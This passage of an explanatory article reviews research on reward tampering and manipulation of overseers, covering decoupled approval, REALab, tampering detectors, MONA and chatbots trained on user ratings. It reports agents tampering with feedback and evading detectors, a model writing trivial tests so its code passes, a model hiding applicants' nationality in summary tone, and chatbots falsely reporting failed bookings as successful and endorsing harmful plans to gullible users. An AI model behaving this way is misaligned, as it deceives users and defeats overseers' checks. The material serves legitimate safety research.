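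$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\sum_k\pi_\theta(k\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

What remains is exactly the average adjustment that the agent would have received without any corruption.

For example, suppose action A deserves a rating of 5, while action B deserves 1 but adds 10 to the next rating. Under ordinary approval, A receives 5 and B receives 11, so training favours B. Suppose instead that the agent uses decoupled approval and takes each action half the time. When it asks about A, the rating is 5 if it has just taken A and 15 if it has just taken B, which averages 10. When it asks about B, the rating is 1 after A and 11 after B, which averages 6.

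| Method | Average rating of A | Average rating of B | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | 5 | 11 | B |
| Decoupled approval, B taken 50% of the time | 10 | 6 | A |
| Decoupled approval, B taken 10% of the time | 6 | 2 | A |

A always leads by 4, which is the true difference, so more powerful tampering does not help B. If B added 1,000 points, A would still lead by 505 to 501, but the ratings would vary so much that the agent would need far more of them to learn anything.

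The overseer does not have to notice the tampering, or even know that it is possible. Subtle tampering earns nothing, whereas under a detection penalty it could earn reward by going unnoticed. But the method does not discourage tampering. If the overseer mistakenly thought B deserved 6 on its merits, training would favour B, and the agent would tamper as a side effect.

### When an action inflates only its own rating

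The proof fails if B raises only the ratings of B. Uesato and colleagues call such an action self-aggrandising. The agent always receives 5 when it asks about A. When it asks about B, it receives 11 if it has just taken B and 1 if it has not.

| How often the agent takes B | Average rating of A | Average rating of B | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 6 | B |
| 40% | 5 | 5 | Neither |
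| 30% | 5 | 4 | A |
| 10% | 5 | 2 | A |

If the agent starts above 40%, training makes B more common, which raises B's average rating further, until the agent takes B almost every time. If it starts below 40%, training makes B less common until the agent almost never takes it. The threshold is the true difference between the actions divided by the inflation, so it falls as the tampering becomes more powerful. If B added 100 points to its own rating, the threshold would be 4%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that some guarantee still holds if actions that inflate their own ratings are rare enough at every step, but they leave the proof to future work.

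Whether corruption cancels therefore depends on the kind of influence the agent has. If an assistant's compliment puts a user in a good mood and the user then rates everything a point higher, the effect cancels. But much persuasion raises the rating of the specific behaviour the assistant is engaged in, as when it argues that good assistants make decisions for their users, and this effect does not cancel.

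Chatbots pose an additional problem because an overseer has to read an answer to judge it, whereas they can judge the action "pick up the block" without anyone picking up the block. A misleading answer can mislead the overseer even when it is only a query, so giving the user a different answer would not protect the overseer.

Tampering can also replace a rating instead of adding to it. Suppose B sets the next rating to 10 regardless of the query. If the agent takes both actions equally often, ratings average 7.5 for A and 5.5 for B, so training still favours A, but the gap is half the true difference. If the agent took B every time, all its ratings would be 10 and it would learn nothing.

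### How tampering can return through a correlation

Even when corruption affects all queries equally, drawing the two actions independently does not always prevent tampering. Uesato and colleagues found this with a version based on Q-learning, which estimates each action's value and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In their small test problem, the desired action deserved a rating of 1, while the tampering action deserved 0 but added 10 to the rating. Tampering had the highest estimate on almost every step.

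This happened because the agent's policy changed during training, so the action it took and the action it asked about were correlated over the whole of training, even though they were drawn independently at each step. While the estimates favoured tampering, the agent mostly tampered and mostly asked about tampering, so its queries about tampering coincided with inflated ratings. Whenever the estimates switched to favour the desired action, the agent mostly took that action and asked about it, received honest ratings, and sharply lowered its estimate for it.

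The remedy is to make larger adjustments for queries the agent rarely makes, in inverse proportion to their probability. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the differences between the estimates converge to the true differences in approval. They ran each method 100 times from random starting estimates and counted the runs in which the agent preferred the desired action more than 80% of the time. This happened in 98% of runs with the correction, 15% without it, and none with ordinary approval.

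They also generated 1,000 small random problems, each with ten situations and four actions, and made the possible corruption larger than the rewards. Success meant earning more than 80% of the true reward earned by the agent that supplied the approval. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval succeeded in all of the problems, while ordinary approval succeeded in 35%.

### The REALab experiment

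Most simulated environments deliver rewards through a channel that the agent cannot touch, so they cannot be used to study tampering. Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a three-dimensional simulated world, to remove this protection. Its feedback is embedded, which means it consists of physical objects in the same world as the agent. A pair of blocks forms a register, and the distance between them represents a number, such as the latest reward. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, much as a passing mood might affect a single rating, while moving the other corrupts every later reading, like a lasting change in a user's preferences.

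In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent collects apples in a large room. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple, worth 10 points, lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to gather the small apples first and then open the door.

Uesato and colleagues compared several training methods on this task. In place of a human overseer, they used a neural network trained on a version of the task with secure rewards. The network could therefore judge actions well, but it was not designed to discourage tampering. They counted an episode as tampering if the true feedback and the feedback the agent observed differed by more than 10 at any point.

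This measure does not distinguish deliberate tampering from accidentally knocking a block aside. Kumar and colleagues know of no principled way to tell the two apart and recommend comparing each agent with a baseline. The baseline agent here received true rewards directly, so it gained nothing from moving the blocks, but it still exceeded the limit in 6% of episodes.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
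|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Baseline with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the registers and ignored the apples. Agents with ordinary approval mostly collected apples, but they picked up and carried registers they passed along the way. Agents with decoupled approval generally walked past registers without picking them up.

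Most of the improvement came from switching from rewards to approval, which cut tampering from 78% to 26% or 18%. The switch both made training myopic and gave the agent ratings from a network that could already do the task. Decoupling cut tampering by another 12 to 14 percentage points, which brought it down to the accidental level in the policy-gradient version.

Each method's results are averaged over only two training runs, although tampering rates differed by less than 3 points between runs for every method except standard reinforcement learning. Scores differed between runs by up to about a point, so the policy-gradient agents' gain from 13.4 to 13.7 may be noise.

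Decoupling made no visible difference in a second task, where the agent had to collect some objects and avoid others. This time Uesato and colleagues had trained the overseer network to disapprove of tampering. Every agent trained on approval tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, while the standard agent tampered in 68%.

Myopic training alone may also be enough if opportunities to tamper lie far from the route a good agent would take. Uesato and colleagues expect decoupling to matter more when each action is large. An instruction such as "prepare the quarterly report" could lead to many smaller steps, some of which tamper with the feedback on that same instruction.

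REALab is also a fairly easy test for decoupled approval. Uesato and colleagues say that their proof's assumption does not strictly hold there. But Kumar and colleagues list among the platform's limitations that the blocks can shift ratings only by a constant amount and cannot permanently raise the ratings of particular actions. The experiment therefore barely tests the self-aggrandising corruption that breaks the proof.

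The registers also have nothing to do with the apples, so an agent can complete the task without discovering that it can move the blocks. Kumar and colleagues had to place some registers closer to the apples so that agents would find out. A personal assistant, by contrast, would inevitably learn how its user reacts, because predicting those reactions is part of its work. Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete" test because a method that fails there should worry developers, but one that succeeds may still fail elsewhere.

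### A detector that missed nothing until training began

Uesato and colleagues also tried to penalise tampering directly. They trained a neural network to detect it from labelled recordings of standard agents and of agents with secure feedback. Then they returned to standard reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty that grew with the probability of tampering estimated by the detector. If this probability rose above 50%, they ended the episode so that the agent could not offset the penalty by tampering further.

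In a test before its use in training, the detector caught every episode in which a previously unseen standard agent tampered. When the detector was then added to the training of the agent with secure feedback, tampering fell from 6% to 2% of episodes. The detector did not cut any episode short, and the average score remained high at 14.4.

When the agent could alter its feedback, the detector failed. The agent tampered in 84% of episodes and scored an average of 1.2. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without being stopped, so the detector missed more than half of the tampering, after missing none in the check. This agent took longer than the standard agent to learn to tamper, and it ended up tampering in a different way. The difference between 84% and 78% is too small to show that the detector made things worse, because results for standard agents varied by about 20 points between runs.

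Uesato and colleagues nevertheless write that a detector with no false negatives should be enough to prevent tampering. If every instance brings a sufficient penalty, the agent gains nothing by tampering. But they measured the detector's misses on the behaviour of one existing agent. To guarantee prevention, the detector would have to catch every kind of tampering that any agent might learn while training against it. As with the detection penalties for lying, the relevant detection rate is the one after this training.

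The failure is a bad sign for detectors elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues think tampering is easier to detect in REALab than in the real world, because there are a limited number of ways to move a few blocks.

Wong and colleagues found much the same problem in a language model. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems and left a loophole that let it overwrite the function that tested its code. Even with penalties from detectors that had been accurate before training, the model still exploited the loophole in most training runs. Four language models used as judges were about equally accurate before training, so a check at that point would not have shown which one to use, but the more capable judges lost less accuracy once training began.

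A more modest use for a detector is to decide whether to release a system. Uesato and colleagues point out that developers could decline to deploy an agent that still tampers. This works best if the agent was not trained against the detector, since such training may teach it to avoid detection rather than to stop tampering. Keeping a second detector for the final check may not solve the problem. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three other judges that were not.

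Uesato and colleagues suggest combining a detector with decoupled approval, but they did not test the combination. A penalty would discourage the tampering that the detector catches, and decoupling would ensure that training did not reward the rest. The combination would be most vulnerable to self-aggrandising tampering that the detector misses.

### Why no method works against every kind of corruption

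In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues prove that without some assumption about how the corruption works, every agent can do very badly.

In their example, a household robot receives the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower. The obvious explanation is that water has short-circuited its sensor, but the robot would observe the same rewards if the shower reward were genuine and the reward for its other work were false. Suppose it observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.2 for baking cakes. These could be the true rewards, or corruption could have replaced every true reward with 1 minus its value, in which case the true rewards are 0 for the shower and 0.8 for baking.

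| What the robot does | True reward if the observations are correct | True reward if they are reversed | Largest shortfall from the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stands in the shower | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Always bakes | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Spends half its time on each | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The robot's rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 whatever it does, so it can gain in one only by losing in the other. More experience doesn't help, because both worlds produce identical observations. Its best option is to split its time, which halves the largest shortfall. By the general theorem, if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst agent.

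This result still holds with decoupling. Even if the robot could ask about the shower from every other room, it could not distinguish honest answers from answers that were all corrupt in the same way. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume a limit on how much of the feedback can be corrupt. If reports from at most two situations are corrupt and the robot can learn about the shower from five, at least three reports will be correct, and a majority vote will reveal the truth. A single situation that the robot's designers have made completely secure would also be enough, if the robot could learn about everything else from there.

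If an agent can learn about a situation's reward only from within that situation, limiting the number of corrupt situations may not be enough for it to perform well. Everitt and colleagues construct problems with this limit in which an ordinary agent does almost as badly as possible, and so does an agent that treats its reward only as evidence about the true reward. Treating reward as evidence was meant to stop agents from arranging flattering feedback. It removes their incentive to do so, but gives them no way to discover which evidence is false.

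Uesato and colleagues instead assume that corruption can occur in every situation but adds equally to all ratings. Designers have to choose an assumption that fits the agent's influence, and either assumption can become false as the agent grows more capable. Two dishonest reports out of five would be outvoted, but an agent that can persuade two people may soon be able to persuade three. When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues shared drafts of their work on a forum, one commenter was nervous about relying on a handwritten model of what reliable feedback is.

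### What the overseer has to know

Decoupled approval also assumes that the overseer's uncorrupted ratings are accurate. The overseer must judge actions that the agent doesn't take, so there may be no result to check the judgement against. In REALab, a trained network acted as the overseer and supplied ratings over roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Uesato and colleagues mention other approval-based methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but these did not use decoupling.

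Uesato and colleagues discuss having the agent itself help the overseer, among other options. But advice that favours the agent's own proposals would be self-aggrandising.

It is also unclear how agents would behave outside training. The proofs that training ends with the right policy cover simple cases, such as a learner that stores a separate estimate for every action in every situation. A neural network extends what it has learned to new situations, and Uesato and colleagues leave open whether it might still have an incentive to tamper there. They used neural networks in their experiments, but tested the agents only in the environment they were trained in. An agent that never tampered because its training environment made tampering difficult could tamper where it was easy.

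### What later researchers kept

Later work has mostly kept the separation of feedback from outcomes but dropped the second, independent action. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), which Uesato also led, describes the decoupling algorithms as a "particularly pure version of process-based feedback". Process-based feedback judges each step by itself, so a step that later changes a user's tastes is not rated higher for doing so. The paper tested this kind of feedback on school mathematics problems, which gave the model no opportunity to influence anyone, so it did not test the argument about tampering.

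In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply myopic training and far-sighted approval to language models. They regard decoupled approval as similar to their method but say it makes stronger assumptions. They also tested a related way of producing approval, in which a frozen model finishes the task and the result determines the rating of the earlier step. An agent that summarised loan applications learned to convey a forbidden fact, the applicant's nationality, through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model used that information in its decisions. The agent had not coordinated with its future self, but its approval still depended on an outcome it could influence.

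Developers of software agents have largely gone back to securing the feedback. In tests of agents that build machine-learning models, *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) found attempts to tamper with the evaluation in about half of the episodes. Locking the evaluation code eliminated these attempts but made a typical run 25% to 31% longer. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) copies only the agent's finished work into a fresh, isolated environment and tests it there. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) bases rewards on a record of the agent's actions, which a program that the agent cannot reach signs as they happen.

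These measures again assume that feedback is secure, an assumption decoupled approval was meant to avoid. They suit tasks that a program can check, but they do not protect human raters from influence.

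## Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

Influencing a human rater often takes several steps. An assistant might first persuade a user to check its work less closely, and later get high ratings for careless work. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the first step because good ratings follow it. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a method from Google DeepMind, keeps later ratings from reinforcing earlier steps by training each step only on its own reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. Like decoupled approval, MONA relies on myopic training, but its overseer rates the action the agent actually takes.

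### One plan under two objectives

The two objectives that Farquhar and colleagues compare are, for an action at step $i$,

$$\text{Ordinary:}\quad \max_\pi\; E\big[r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\cdots\big]$$

$$\text{MONA:}\quad \max_\pi\; \big(r^I_i+r^A_i\big)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that shrinks later rewards. MONA's reward has two parts, the immediate reward $r^I_i$ and the overseer's approval $r^A_i$. Any concern for the future has to come through $r^A_i$.

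Suppose an assistant prepares a charity's accounts. In the first step it proposes how the treasurer should check them, and in the second it prepares them and receives a rating. A careful check leads to honest work and a 6. A quick check lets the assistant hide its mistakes and get a 9. The overseer, who has not noticed this opportunity, simply thinks that the careful check is the more sensible proposal. With invented numbers and $\gamma=1$:

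| | Careful check | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's approval of step 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Treasurer's rating at step 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Credit for step 1 under ordinary training | 11 | 12 |
| Credit for step 1 under MONA | 5 | 3 |

Ordinary training favours the quick check and MONA favours the careful one, even though both use the same approval scores. MONA would still favour the careful check if the quick check led to a rating of 900. The overseer has to prefer the honest first step, but doesn't have to detect the manipulation. If the overseer gave both proposals a 5, MONA wouldn't push the assistant towards either, and the assistant's choice would depend on its existing habits.

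Farquhar and colleagues prove the general point with the kind of causal diagram that Everitt and colleagues used. MONA removes the incentive to use an action to control later situations or rewards, but leaves an incentive to control the approval of that same action. If the assistant could talk the overseer into giving the quick check a 6, MONA would reinforce the persuasion.

### Why rewarding each step is not enough

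MONA rests on the same argument as the process-based feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. If users rate each action by itself, training does not reward an assistant for changing their tastes. The paper's experiments also show how outcome feedback can reward a bad process. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of school mathematics problems wrong, close to the 22.3% for a model trained on written solutions. But where the final answer was right, the first model's reasoning contained a mistake 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the second. These last two figures are rough because the human raters often disagreed. The paper also points out that judging a process takes more expertise than judging a result. For example, only a chip designer can judge each step of a chip's design, but anyone can measure how much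 power the chip uses.

Feedback on each step protects against manipulation only if training does not also pass later rewards back to earlier steps. In an interview with Filan (2025), *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said that "process supervision" once meant something like MONA, but now usually means rewarding individual steps while still maximising their sum. The ordinary training in the accounts example works this way.

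### Tests that are too easy to pass

The first MONA experiment resembles the accounts example. Farquhar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code depended mainly on the share of the model's own tests that the code passed. The researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

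The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning over ten runs each, using the same feedback for both. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was repeating one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote code that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. The ordinary model earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on a hidden set of thorough tests.

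Filan asked why MONA did not also produce trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner thought that the Gemini rater probably scored more comprehensive tests slightly higher, despite its instructions. The team had not tried a rater that scored only correctness. Lindner considered this slight bias realistic, because a person would also find ten identical tests odd. The result therefore depends partly on the overseer rating the preparatory step at least slightly below honest work, which is a weaker requirement than recognising a trick.

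### A forbidden fact hidden in a summary

In the second experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. This decision matched whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. A correct decision scored 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

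Over five runs, MONA models reached roughly that limit, while ordinary models exceeded it. Neither kind set off the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, scores fell sharply for the ordinary models but not for the MONA models. The ordinary models had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. For an applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio when the applicant was Welsh and warned of very little disposable income when the applicant was English.

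The monitor's penalty did not cause this concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. They suspect Gemini avoided mentioning nationality before this training. Lindner said that MONA's success here might not hold up under stronger training. Summaries may carry accidental traces of nationality, and MONA does reward the second step for learning to read those traces.

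### Blocking the camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns a point for each box in the hole, so it can score twice by first blocking the camera's view with a box.

Farquhar and colleagues based approval on an expert program they had trained to push in only one box. An action's approval was the reward the expert could expect to collect after that action. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval, because the expert would never go on to push in a second box.

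*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the data that the MONA team released. Agents with ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. MONA agents never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes. In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training removed this behaviour, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

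The researchers also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from 1 to the full 50. The agent cheated again at long horizons. When they added random errors to the approval, agents with very short horizons were incompetent, but agents with a range of moderate horizons still behaved well without cheating. Lindner put this range at about 5 to 15 steps and was surprised by how little the errors mattered. He expected systematic errors to be more dangerous, since an overseer with a consistent bias might keep rewarding the same preparatory step.

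### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA will not learn a good strategy that its overseer cannot appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of "Move 37", which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder, so a human overseer would probably have given it low approval. Filan thought this example was too pessimistic, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested measuring the limitation by training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur-level program and seeing how far the trained program surpassed its overseer.

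A MONA agent could surpass its overseer to some extent. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately measures how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. Lindner compared this to supervising students, because he can recognise that a student's research proposal is excellent even if he couldn't have thought of it himself.

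The experiments provide little evidence of how much MONA can reduce performance. In all three, the researchers chose the flaw in the reward, so giving up reward improved the real result. Performance would suffer in tasks where the reward is correct and the overseer's understanding is limited. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because reward hacking could usually still be detected and fixed.

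### Manipulation within a single step

If a single flattering answer gets a higher rating than an honest one, MONA reinforces the flattery. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not address this problem. The same problem also appeared in their programming experiment, where a model could write code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. They discouraged this by penalising long programs.

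This gap matters for chatbots. Lindner described RLHF as "kind of MONA already", because developers typically train a model on ratings of single responses. On that view, short-sighted training with human approval is already common, and MONA does not remove the flattery that RLHF produces.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that manipulation within one step is usually easier to detect, since the system has fewer ways to mislead people and less chance to lead them into unfamiliar situations. That depends on how long a step is. Lindner suggested rating an agent's approach after an hour of work instead of its results after a day, but an agent could do a lot of persuading in an hour. He would choose the longest step in which the system could not cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, which might be very short for a persuasive system.

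### When approval depends on outcomes

The overseer has to forecast the future, and a better forecast can make MONA less safe. Suppose the overseer in the accounts example could perfectly predict the treasurer's rating and used it as the approval for step 1. The quick check would receive 9 and the careful check 6, so MONA would reward the manipulation just as ordinary training does. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original reward. Although this is ideal when the reward is correct, it removes all protection against a wrong one.

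Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for overseers to ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. They expect that it will often be better for overseers to judge how useful the action would be if the agent carried on, without seeing what the agent then does. Delegating this forecast is riskier. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. In practice, when a frozen model finished the task, the loan agent again hid the nationality in its summaries, using tone. The method that depends most on outcomes, in which an overseer watches the whole outcome and passes the reward back, is ordinary reinforcement learning.

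Human forecasts can also leak information about outcomes into the overseer's approval. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that an overseer who imagines the future can be fooled by what they imagine. For example, they might approve of the first paragraph of an AI's book because they foresee liking the finished book, without realising that they would like it because it was effective propaganda. Lindner agreed that the best possible policy under MONA could exploit this, but thought training was unlikely to find that policy because the early steps towards such a plan would rarely earn extra approval.

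Filan gave an example in which MONA would still train an AI to manipulate its overseer. An AI that makes chemicals happens to make one that leaves its overseer slightly euphoric. The overseer foresees giving it a thumbs up, takes this as a good sign and approves now, so training pushes the AI towards stronger versions. Lindner had no general answer and said that how much this matters depends on how likely such cases are. They agreed that MONA fails when the overseer can predict the result but not the method. An overseer who doesn't foresee the good result won't reward the preparation, and one who also foresees how it comes about will disapprove. Lindner thought this combination of foresight and ignorance was unusual in a person, but it fits a manager who sets a target and leaves the details to others fairly well.

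### Approval from a learned model

The Camera Dropbox expert could already do the task, but a real overseer may not be able to. In March 2026 Heath, an independent researcher, tried replacing the expert with a learned overseer. One simple model predicted the chance of intended behaviour, another predicted the chance of cheating, and the difference between the two predictions served as the approval.

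| Training | Training steps | Cheating | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, expert approval | About 1,000,000 | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 1,536 | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows are only limited confirmation of the original result, because Heath took these figures from the original team's files. Heath did rerun the simplest version of the experiment, which uses no neural network.

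The agent with learned approval mostly failed to do anything useful. Heath attributes this to weak optimisation, since the agent had less than a hundredth of the original training and did not return to blocking the camera. This explanation of the low score is reasonable, but it makes the 0% cheating rate uninformative, because an agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little opportunity to cheat. The learned models may also have been too crude for the agent to learn either the task or the cheating from them. Heath notes that with longer training the agent could become competent or start cheating again. Most of the results come from single runs.

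As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of MONA on a larger language model. Lindner said in 2025 that the team had wanted realistic demonstrations but had struggled to make multi-step reinforcement learning work on language models at all. He expected this to be much easier by then.

### Incentives that short-sighted training can hide

Even if the training objective leaves out later rewards, those rewards may still influence which system the developers end up with. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their results by changing their own future inputs, as a news recommender might by making its readers more predictable. The paper calls the incentive to do this hidden if the learner does not act on it, and revealed if a change in the training set-up leads the learner to pursue it.

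In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns an agent half a point more on the current turn but loses it a full point on the next. A short-sighted agent should therefore defect every time and average −0.5, although constant cooperation would average 0. Cooperation in this game stands for any sacrifice an agent makes now to improve its later situation, including effort spent on manipulating someone.

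Agents trained myopically by a simple policy-gradient method almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents then learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each agent's own training still ignored future rewards, but agents that had been cooperating were receiving the benefits by the time of selection, so they scored higher and were copied.

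Even without selection, Q-learning set to ignore all future reward settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous turn, so it associates cooperation with the good rewards that follow. A similar correlation brought tampering back in the uncorrected Q-learning version of decoupled approval.

Krueger and colleagues tried moving agents between copies of the environment so that each agent's sacrifice benefited whichever agent came next. This cut cooperation to near its original level in most cases, though cooperation remained as high as 20% with ten agents and selection after every turn. The method did not work well in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training improved predictions of what users would click, but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared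 only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, so a test on weak systems could have missed it.

These were tiny learners in environments that the researchers had built to contain the incentive. But AI companies also choose among the systems they train. A company could use MONA at every step of an assistant's training, try out several versions, and keep the one whose users were happiest after six months. If one version happened to make its users easier to please, the company would be selecting for the long-term influence that MONA had kept out of the training objective.

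## Language models trained on ratings from users who can be misled

MONA removes the reward for setting up a later rating, but a chatbot can also win a high rating with a single misleading reply. Companies still have a commercial reason to train on users' ratings, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are free and paid raters are expensive. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what a chatbot learns when some users reward replies that harm them or replies whose truth they cannot check.

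### Four simulated settings

Other language models played the users. In most runs the chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In the therapy setting, a user describes a problem such as an addiction or a violent temper, hints at giving in to it, and rates one reply. In the booking setting, the user wants a ticket or a table, but the chatbot's booking tool always returns an error that the user cannot see. In the advice setting, the user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling or skipping medication. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings. In the political setting, the user asks for the chatbot's opinion in words that reveal their own.

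In each round of training, the simulated users rated conversations from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples, then made the chatbot's replies more like the first group and less like the second. The new version held fresh conversations, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

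| Setting | Average rating before training | Average rating after training | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 4.30 | 8.61 | To endorse drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking | 2.91 | 8.28 | To claim that failed bookings had succeeded |
| Advice | 8.35 | 9.50 | To play down risks so that users went ahead |
| Political | 6.76 | 9.62 | To agree strongly with any view, however extreme |

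These figures come from runs in which every user would reward the bad behaviour. In the advice setting, a user who was a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of the drug that prevented organ rejection, and the trained chatbot suggested taking a little break from it.

Williams and colleagues had not been sure of this result, because the chatbot found new replies only through random variation and its safety training worked against most of the replies that earned high ratings. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. In Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiments, limiting a model's chance to try new replies had kept it mostly honest. In the chatbot study, a little variation was enough to lead to harmful behaviour, because a slightly more indulgent reply already earned a slightly better rating. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with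 up to 27 billion parameters.

### Targeting 2% of users

Few real people would reward a therapist for endorsing a relapse, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users rated sound advice highly, but a minority, whom the researchers call gameable, rated validation highly. The chatbot also saw notes on each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

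Even when only 2% of users could be misled, the chatbot learned to endorse harmful plans for those users while treating the rest appropriately. In one comparison, a restaurant owner wrote that he had shouted at his staff and his wife and wanted to stop. The chatbot praised his courage and asked about the causes of his anger if notes described him as open to feedback, but told him to yell more often if they described him as believing the chatbot was infallible.

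The notes matter because endorsing harmful plans raises ratings from gameable users but lowers them from others. After training only on gameable users, a chatbot's average rating rose from 4.30 to 8.61 with those users and fell from 6.79 to 1.42 with the others. If a chatbot could not tell the two groups apart, endorsing harmful plans would raise its overall average only if more than about 55% of users were gameable. If it can tell them apart, it can gain higher ratings by endorsing such plans only to gameable users, however rare they are. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users received higher average ratings from both groups after training, so a company that looked only at satisfaction would have seen an improvement.

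The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster when the notes described gameable users as liking red and the others as liking blue, with no mention of gullibility. In another version, the two groups opened with identical messages, and the chatbot had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It did so imperfectly, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

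The researchers argue in a post, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that the number of gameable users probably matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. If that is right, a company with hundreds of millions of users would have plenty of examples even if only one in ten thousand was gameable.

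### Harmful replies with kind reasons

The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to reason in a private scratchpad before it replied. In rare cases it wrote openly about exploiting the user. Far more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. According to the notes in one extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The chatbot advised him against it in only one of 20 responses.

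If someone had asked this chatbot Christiano's question about what it was trying to achieve, it would probably have answered that it was trying to help. The scratchpads are weak evidence about its motives, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches a reply, and because it was repeatedly prompted to justify its goals. But they suggest that training on ratings can distort the explanations a questioner would rely on, even though the training never rewarded the scratchpad.

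### Adding safety data

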